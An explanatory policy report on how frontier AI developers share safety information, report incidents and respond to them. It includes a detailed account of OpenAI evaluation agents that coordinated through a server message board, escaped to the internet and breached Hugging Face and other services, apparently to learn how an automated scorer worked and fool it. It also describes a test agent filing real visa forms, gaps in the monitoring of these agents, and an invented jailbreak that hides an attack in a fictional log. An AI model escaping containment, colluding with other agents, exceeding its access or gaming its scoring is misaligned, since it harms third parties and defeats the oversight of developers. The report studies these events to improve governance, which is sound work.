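# Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response for frontier AI: what each does and how to design them

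## What the three tools are and what each is for

Companies and governments use information sharing, incident reporting and incident response to deal with danger from the most capable AI systems. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge, not triggered by any particular event. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority that a defined kind of event has happened. Incident response means containing an event, limiting its harm and restoring safe operation. The three overlap in practice, and people use the names loosely.

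*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to train and then serve as the base for many applications. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models; laws draw the line by computing power, revenue or both. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking the developer. An AI agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, so that it can browse the web, run code or fill in a form while pursuing a goal. Safety evaluations are tests, usually before release, for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. They catch the failures that somebody thought to test for, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu,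 Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that real use can produce failures no tester anticipated. Several incidents in 2026 also happened during the evaluations themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum's division

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a short brief published on 12 May, distinguishes the three tools most clearly. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as "an industry-supported non-profit". When the brief appeared, the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the sort of companies that have reporting duties. The Forum runs a sharing agreement among those members and, according to its slides for a government workshop on 14 May, has no part in mandatory reporting. This background doesn't make its definitions wrong, but it is a reason to examine their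 boundaries closely. The boundary around near misses (events that could readily have become incidents but did not) is disputed.

According to the Forum, information sharing is proactive. Developers, researchers, governments and civil society groups share findings, threat intelligence and lessons to prepare for trouble, and everyone both gives and receives. Sharing therefore depends on trust, and it quickly loses value once participants fear that a candid disclosure will lead to a penalty or lawsuit, or help a rival. Incident reporting is reactive. When an event meets certain criteria, the developer notifies an authority, usually because a law or order requires it, though the Forum acknowledges that companies may also report voluntarily. Incident response happens in real time, under pressure and with poor information. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, with help from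 outside lawyers, forensic consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies.

The Forum compares the tools by timing, direction, purpose and actors. Adding what triggers each tool, and its legal force in December 2026, gives this comparison:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; participants share what they learn | An event that meets set criteria | Discovery of an incident |
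| Timing | Continuous | After the event, within a fixed period | Real time |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, usually developer to authority | Depends on the event |
| Participants | Developers, researchers, governments, civil society | The developer files; a regulator or other authority receives | The developer's own teams, outside specialists, affected parties |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
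| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory for defined events in the EU and California, and in New York and Illinois from 2027; otherwise voluntary | US federal guidance is voluntary |

In October, a White House task force declared that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then gave a senior defence official the job of designing a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that at the end of November, still no US federal law clearly required a company to report an agent that breaks out of its test environment. State laws do require reports, but only of a narrow class of events, and in Fischer and Presta's judgment no breakout so far has clearly qualified.

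### The failure each tool addresses

Information sharing is meant to keep developers from repeating one another's mistakes. Models from different companies often have the same weakness. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, worked on many language models besides the one it was developed on. A flaw that one company finds is therefore quite likely to affect its competitors' models too, but the company has little reason to tell them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) noted early that the harms of disclosure, above all bad publicity, fall on the company that discloses, while the benefits spread across everyone else. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) adds that a developer has even less reason to go first if it cannot trust competitors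 to do the same, which makes this a standard collective action problem.

There is some evidence that frontier developers have this problem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without adequate safeguards, and its models compromised another company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. It apparently took public news of one case to make the others look. It is less clear whether a private warning months earlier would have had the same effect.

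Incident reporting informs the authority of incidents it may not know about. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then, Fischer and Presta write, sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings rather than waiting to finish its investigation. A reporting rule addresses both problems by setting a deadline and naming a recipient.

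Incident response addresses harm that continues or recurs. In a case Hoefer describes, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. But the same behaviour came back after three months, and preventing that kind of recurrence is up to whoever controls the agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) therefore advises developers to build the means to block or terminate an agent before they need it. It was published by three US agencies, NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency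 (NSA), and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI.

### An invented case

Suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch. In March a tester at Alder finds that the company's model will help a user break into industrial control systems if the user hides the request, piece by piece, in a fictional maintenance log. Nobody has been harmed. Alder fixes the safeguard within a week.

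Alder could now share with other developers the pattern of the attack, a test that reveals it and an outline of the repair, without describing how it built its model. But Alder's lawyers worry about how the admission would look, so it sends nothing. In June a stranger successfully uses the same attack on Birch's model, and a town's water pumps stop for nine hours.

Birch must now respond. Its staff close the stranger's account, block the pattern, preserve the logs and tell the water company which controllers the stranger asked about, so that engineers know where to look. Birch must also report the incident to an authority. The authority cannot repair Birch's model, but it may know of an odd failure at a second utility that Birch has not heard about, and it can ask other developers whether their models have the same vulnerability. Once the pumps are running, Birch's analysis becomes worth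 sharing too, because Alder may well learn from it that the June version of the trick gets past the March repair.

None of the three tools is enough alone in this example. If Birch only responds, the water comes back on but a third developer remains exposed. If Birch only reports, an official gets an accurate account but the pumps stay off. As the Forum rightly warns, a duty to report does not create the capacity to act. Sharing looks the most powerful here, because a message in March might have prevented the incident. But Birch could have ignored the message, and sharing among companies would not have informed any public body.

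A company can comply with the rules for one tool without using the others. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, points out that the EU's reporting regime does not require developers to share the lessons of an incident routinely across the industry. A company could therefore report an incident fully to the EU without its competitors learning anything from it.

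It is less clear whether Alder should have had to report its discovery in March. The Forum would leave it to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad compulsory triggers bury the authority in reports and discourage companies from passing on early warnings. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. (Alder's finding might strictly be a vulnerability, with "near miss" reserved for a case where an outsider discovers the trick and gives up halfway.) A compulsory report would have warned the authority three months before the pumps stopped, provided that someone there had the time and knowledge to read it. Under the voluntary arrangement, Alder's lawyers decided whether the discovery was shared.

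### Where the ideas came from

The idea of information sharing came from cybersecurity. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies tell one another about cyber attacks, as a possible model for AI. By 2020 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, had started the AI Incident Database. Volunteers and contractors gathered its first entries by hand from public sources. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, later built a monitor that uses a machine-learning model to scan news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026) noted that voluntary initiatives were still doing most of the reporting.

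Public databases mostly record what has already become public. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) counted more than 2,000 reports in the AI Incident Database but objected that it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out vulnerabilities and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database's definition includes "near harm" events. The gap therefore probably has more to do with what reaches the editors than with its rules for inclusion.

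Kolt and colleagues proposed getting information directly from developers, who would disclose three kinds: how they build and deploy their models, what risks and harms they have found (including near misses), and what they have done about them. Governments would receive all of it, while other developers and independent experts would receive only the material on risks, harms and remedies. An incident report shared with them would therefore describe the dangerous use but not the model's architecture or training data. Alder could have sent its warning on those terms. A reciprocity rule would keep out free riders, because a developer that contributed nothing would receive nothing from the others.

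Kolt and colleagues thought the scheme could begin voluntarily, with anonymous reports to competitors and perhaps an upfront payment that each developer would earn back by taking part in good faith. Legislators could instead write it into regulation, protecting those who report from liability and penalizing those who misreport.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for an expert report in September 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025. They backed no particular bill but recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine that they note means much the same as "incident reporting" in transport safety. A government setting up such a system has to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may file one, and who can see it. They argued for the system mainly because it lets a regulator learn of new kinds of harm without having listed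 them all in advance. This is in tension with the Forum's wish for precise thresholds, and they acknowledge the difficulty, saying that criteria should be broad enough to capture surprises but narrow enough to be useful. Later in 2025, California's SB 53 made reports compulsory for a short list of events.

### How usage differs

Much of what Kolt and colleagues call reporting counts as sharing under the Forum's definitions, because the recipient is a competitor or an academic. Bommasani and colleagues include voluntary reports from users and the public in a reporting system. Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, divide incident management into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report), and "report" covers coordination with affected parties, notice to government and publication. This makes reporting, and some of what the Forum calls sharing, the last stage of incident response.

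Other sources group these tools differently. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance among the needs of AI security, a category that covers threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. The same agenda lists playbooks "for responding to and reporting" incidents separately, so reporting appears under both items. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, scores official channels, legal duties, coverage of near misses and exchange between institutions as a single mechanism.

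The word "incident" has two senses. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on an AI system, such as theft of its weights, from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. Cybersecurity teams have long experience with attacks on computer systems. NIST planned separate work on misuse and malfunction. In November 2026, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

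The Forum is right that people treat the three tools as interchangeable. It also claims that this confusion produces schemes too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight, which is plausible, but it names no scheme that failed for this reason. The 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because it uses one word for everything and still sends each kind of information to a suitable recipient. The vocabulary seems to matter less than whether somebody has decided who receives what, and what that recipient can do with it. By that standard, notifying an authority about a particular event is reporting, whether or not a law requires it. Which tool should cover near misses is a policy choice that no definition will settle.

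## One incident followed through all three: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The three researchers investigated at OpenAI's invitation, on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

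Both companies published dated accounts, so readers can trace who knew what and when. The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | Who learned what | Channel | Days from 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off an intruder it cannot identify | Its own monitoring | 2 |
| 16 July | The public and Hugging Face's users learn of the breach; law enforcement knows by now | Blog post; report to unnamed agencies | 5 |
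| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the breach to OpenAI's test | Direct contact about stolen credentials | 9 |
| 21 July | The public learns that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI blog post | 10 |
| 27 July | The public gets a technical timeline | Hugging Face blog post | 16 |
| 28 July | The public learns of accounts on four other services | Update to OpenAI's post | 17 |
| 5 August | Security professionals hear how the agents communicated | OpenAI talk at the Black Hat conference | 25 |
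| 26 August | The public gets OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood report | Publication | 46 |

### Six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note on Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran from which its agents could install software. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time, about 55 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents might be involved in the breach. OpenAI disclosed the team's discovery in the technical report it published on 26 August.

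On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. It then took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on a rebuilt server on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day.

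According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Staff had therefore noticed the behaviour twice, but the information had not reached the people who needed it. OpenAI accepted slightly different degrees of blame in its two publications of 26 August. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, says they "should have".

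This account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's review to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation from it. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* adds some independent reporting from unnamed people, one of whom described earlier tests in which monitoring systems were disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether those tests were related to the July attack.

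### The intrusion and Hugging Face's response

Published accounts give three different starting dates, mostly because they cover different stages of the same event. OpenAI starts from 8 July, when its agents regained internet access. Hugging Face starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and ends at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, just under four and a half days, but this includes the agents' work on another company's servers, which they used as a base. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* relays Reuters reporting that dates the escape to 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI later gave the same 11 to 13 July dates for the compromise of Hugging Face's systems.

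Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to its 27 July summary (quoted at length in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The true total may be higher, since some actions may not have been recovered. Of those recovered, 7,677 (44%) took place on Saturday 11 July (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents did much less damage to customers than this access would have allowed. The only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

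Hugging Face detected the intrusion, though not especially quickly, with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had raised signals during the attack, but nobody had given them high enough priority or connected them. Nearly 58 hours, most of them over a weekend, passed between the first theft of secrets and the last recorded action, which came after the security team had cut network access. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests weekend cover was part of the problem.

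Containment went better. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced credentials, all without knowing who the attacker was. While stopping the intrusion, it also retrieved some of the agents' logs from their outside base and later used them to reconstruct the attack.

Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company finished the analysis in hours and says such work would usually take days. In its public notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need one.

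That notice came three days after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face told users to replace their access tokens and described the attacker as an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. It could not yet say whether the agents had reached customer data, and the answer came 11 days later.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own test

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. Reuters had reported that the companies did not communicate until 20 July. According to Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said that the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. The two accounts could both be true, because Reuters's sources may have meant contact about responsibility for the attack.

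OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It was set off by unusual use of Artifactory credentials as agents moved deeper into OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI cloud service.

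At this point nobody at OpenAI had connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders searched files that the agents had left in an account on an outside storage service and found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own breach. While investigating that breach, it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account, which meant that the two companies had been investigating the same attack.

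OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public notice of 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but the attribution depended on what Hugging Face knew. If the companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner, provided Hugging Face had found the server name by then.

Most of OpenAI's delay was in detecting the attack. It notified Hugging Face roughly a day after the alert and the public a day after that. Tom's Hardware counted ten days from the attack to the admission, which is correct for the public notice, but OpenAI told Hugging Face after nine.

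On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the unreleased model family behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### Changes to OpenAI's incident handling

The changes OpenAI promised on 26 August deal largely with the failure to escalate. The company is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended, to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will list the behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a severity for each. It will also specify which teams must respond and who can pause a run, isolate a system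 or approve a restart.

Alongside the protocol, OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and evaluations. It had such monitors before July but did not run them on the evaluations that led to the attack. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

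On 27 June, responders confirmed that an alert reflected real activity and let the evaluation continue. The 30-minute rule would have required a pause only if OpenAI had put a network scan in its most severe category, and in August it was still developing the severity framework. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had used hindsight to improve the monitors for its review of this incident, and the next one may look different.

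OpenAI's plan has much less on telling outsiders. The protocol covers notice to affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention authorities or other developers.

### Notice to authorities

Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by 16 July, but did not name the agencies. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records FBI involvement. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities.

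Less is known about what OpenAI reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it gives no date or agency. OpenAI's technical report includes a table of events timed to the minute, which lists no notice to an authority. KQED also reported that California's law did not require notice for this kind of event.

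Other officials then went to OpenAI for information. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that by 4 August, two weeks after the attribution, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records of the breach. In September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive with questions. What OpenAI had told the authorities it contacted evidently did not satisfy these officials.

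### Notice to other affected parties

On 28 July, a week after taking responsibility, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the same incident, and a few more during other evaluations. The agents had used one of the four accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. It did not give dates for these notices, so readers cannot calculate how long each owner waited.

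The agents had also broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. They took full control of the application and used it as their base for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents first ran code there on 9 July, 19 days before Reuters reported the compromise. Modal said that its own platform was never compromised.

Telling a service's owner informs the person whose account the agents used only if the service passes the message on. Agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials belonging to users, and Hugging Face's general advice on 16 July to replace access tokens would have protected those users if they followed it. Earlier, on 26 May, agents in an unrelated test had used leaked tokens to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July breach, and its report gives no date on which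 it told Hugging Face.

### What other developers learned

OpenAI's quickest notice to an outsider went to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI reported a flaw on 6 July, one day after finding that agents had taken over the server. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that by 28 July, JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. JFrog could repair these for all its customers, including any AI developers. But a report about a software flaw would not have warned another developer that agents in separate tests might start working together.

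OpenAI describes no private warning to other frontier developers in its report and blog posts, although it was part of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. As far as the public record shows, its competitors learned of the incident when everyone else did. Matias and Zhang describe similar incidents at other firms that came to light only afterwards, so competitors did act on the news.

The first public notice gave few details. Three days after it appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives and safety researchers were demanding more information. The security company Penligent had listed eight aspects of the attack that it considered undisclosed, including how the agents got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face published the first detailed account on 27 July. That same day, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, released a post-mortem that hundreds of corporate security chiefs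 had reviewed. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the instructions that OpenAI had given the agents.

The slower reports corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer relying on the July explanation might have secured its answer keys but left its scoring system unchanged. Even the August reports were incomplete. On 25 September, outside researchers published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked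 Hugging Face* (Swarm traces), which describes many previously unknown actions by the agents, all reconstructed from evidence that was already public.

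## Sharing information between developers and with governments

By late May 2026, a team at OpenAI had noticed that agents in separate tests were leaving messages for one another. Any other company running many agents had reason to want to know this. For such a warning to protect anyone, several steps must succeed between the person who finds the problem and the person who can fix it.

### From a finding to a repair

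Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose tester hid an industrial attack in a fictional maintenance log, wants to warn others. The participants in the sharing arrangement must first have agreed on what subject it covers. If the subject is too broad, Alder's warning arrives with forty others and may be overlooked. Alder's lawyers can correctly say that the log trick isn't covered if the subject is too narrow. The participants also have to decide whom to admit. Members should be able to act on what they receive and keep it confidential, but many candidates can do only one of these. A water company, for example, could make good use of Alder's warning but has probably never had to protect a working jailbreak.

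Next, Alder removes anything from the finding that identifies people or exposes its business, such as customers' names and the model's design. It also removes anything that would help an attacker more than a defender. This is harder because Birch needs to reproduce the attack to find out whether its own model is vulnerable. One solution is to send the same disguise wrapped around a harmless request.

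Alder then labels the message to show who may see it. Cybersecurity teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of coloured labels. Red restricts a message to the people who received it, amber to those who need it in their organisation and sometimes its clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear lets anyone read it. The labels only control who sees the message, so separate terms have to limit how recipients use it. Without those terms, Birch could use Alder's jailbreak in a sales pitch.

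Finally, somebody has to ask the recipients what they did with the information. Useful answers include "tested, vulnerable, repaired on 9 April" and "tested, not vulnerable". Without this step, organisers cannot tell whether the arrangement works any better than a mailing list, but they can easily skip it because the information has already been shared by then.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

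The Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it the job of building secure sharing channels when it launched in July 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, all its member firms signed the agreement after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. The Forum had already tried some briefings, alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic published and to OpenAI's threat reports. This material was much easier to share than findings a company would rather keep private, because both companies were publishing it anyway.

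The six members may share three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, which means tampering with what a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

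Alder's log trick is a vulnerability. OpenAI's discovery that its agents were exchanging messages would probably count as a capability of concern, since the Forum lists model autonomy there. The agreement's scope therefore probably allowed OpenAI to warn the others, but sharing is voluntary, so OpenAI could also say nothing. Some harms, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a distressed teenager, seem to fall outside all three categories.

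The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the material. They may use it to defend existing systems by detecting threats, monitoring for anomalies, assessing vulnerabilities and improving safeguards. They may also use it for incident response plans, safer model development, evaluations, safety research and internal safety guidance. Birch could therefore use Alder's jailbreak to generate training examples that close a known safety gap, but not to make its model more capable in general. These two uses will sometimes be hard to separate, because a model that learns to recognise disguised industrial attacks also learns something about industrial systems. The Forum's publications describe no audit or penalty for a member that uses the material for a purpose that isn't permitted.

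The narrow scope and the list of uses also help members protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, since a member can describe an attack without sharing its model design or product plans. The Forum says it built legal and technical systems for both purposes, but it has not explained how they work, for instance whether a lawyer checks each message before it is sent.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are biology or cybersecurity requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It said then that sharing had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety. By May it was making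 the stronger claim that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example of such an improvement.

Outsiders can check who belongs to the Forum, what it says the agreement covers and when it announced the signing. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the page that collects the Forum's publications on the subject, lists only the announcement, the progress update and the brief, not the agreement itself. The Forum also has not said how many warnings members sent, whether some members only received them, how long a typical warning took, or how often a recipient fixed anything. It makes sense to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but publishing counts and delays would let outsiders judge the arrangement and would be of little use to an attacker. It is credible that the members exchanged useful material, but there is little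 public evidence of how much difference it made.

### Why rivals share or withhold

A hypothetical example shows how strong the collective action problem among developers can be. Suppose each of six developers could send one warning a year. For each warning, the sender loses 8 units of value through staff time, embarrassment and lost advantage, and each of the other five gains 10. If everyone sends one, each developer gains 50 from the others' warnings and loses 8 from its own, for a net gain of 42. A developer that stays silent while the others send keeps the full 50. Each developer is 8 better off staying silent whatever the others do, but if all six stay silent, none of them gains anything.

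Under the reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues proposed, silent members receive nothing, so sending is worth 42 and silence is worth zero. No such rule appears in the Forum's publications, and one would be hard to enforce because it is hard to tell whether a silent company found nothing or withheld what it found. A free rider could also contribute several trivial jailbreaks while holding back a serious one.

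The drawbacks and benefits of sharing also vary by subject. A developer has more to lose from sharing a warning if it reveals what an unreleased model can do, if a plaintiff could later obtain it, or if sharing it triggers a duty to report. Developers also have a selfish reason to prevent a rival's catastrophe, because the public and legislators may blame the whole industry. This may partly explain why the six companies could agree on biological weapons and hacking.

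### Antitrust, privilege and the 2015 Act

Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can get companies into legal trouble even when they have no written agreement. Regulators are unlikely to object if developers compare jailbreaks, but they might object if developers compare release dates or promise not to launch until everyone has fixed a flaw. Some of the most useful warnings carry a similar risk, because a developer that tells competitors it found a problem serious enough to delay a release is also telling them about its product plans.

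In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director asked a congressional subcommittee in June for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He singled out adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a model on a rival's outputs without permission. He also wanted to know when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public. The Forum says its agreement complies with antitrust law, so the uncertainty presumably concerns sharing outside that agreement. Meserole gave no example of antitrust fears stopping a company from sharing a warning, so it is hard to tell how large this obstacle is.

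Legal privilege can also discourage companies from sharing information. US courts generally protect confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, but the company can lose that protection by showing them to an outsider. Lawyers often direct the investigation after an incident, partly to gain this protection. Alder can still share the underlying facts, such as the attack pattern and the repair, because privilege doesn't cover facts. Its lawyers will want to hold back their analysis of what the company did wrong, though Birch might learn the most from it.

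For ordinary cyber threats, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these worries. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with federal agencies. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the Act's protections as limits on liability, safeguards for legal privilege and an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records. APPA, the trade association for publicly owned power utilities, says the Act also gives antitrust protection.

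Of the Forum's three categories, the Act suits threats best and capabilities of concern worst. An attempt to steal model weights is a cyber threat in the usual sense. A jailbreak may qualify too, since the Act covers methods of defeating a security control, but lawyers could dispute whether a model's trained refusal is a security control. A finding that a model can help someone design a pathogen probably doesn't qualify.

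The Act may also expire this month. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported fears that the government was receiving less information as a result. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, then in February extended it to 30 September without substantive changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says these short renewals and lapses made it hard for companies to plan. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that the current extension ends on 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want protection through 2035.

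The main obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, chair of the homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. A stopgap spending bill that House members introduced on 8 December would briefly extend the Act again, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

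### Plans for a sharing centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure sectors such as energy and water. The government has since started other groups with overlapping work. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities found by AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

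The cybersecurity agency CISA is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. By contrast, a report covered by Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are planning a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers.

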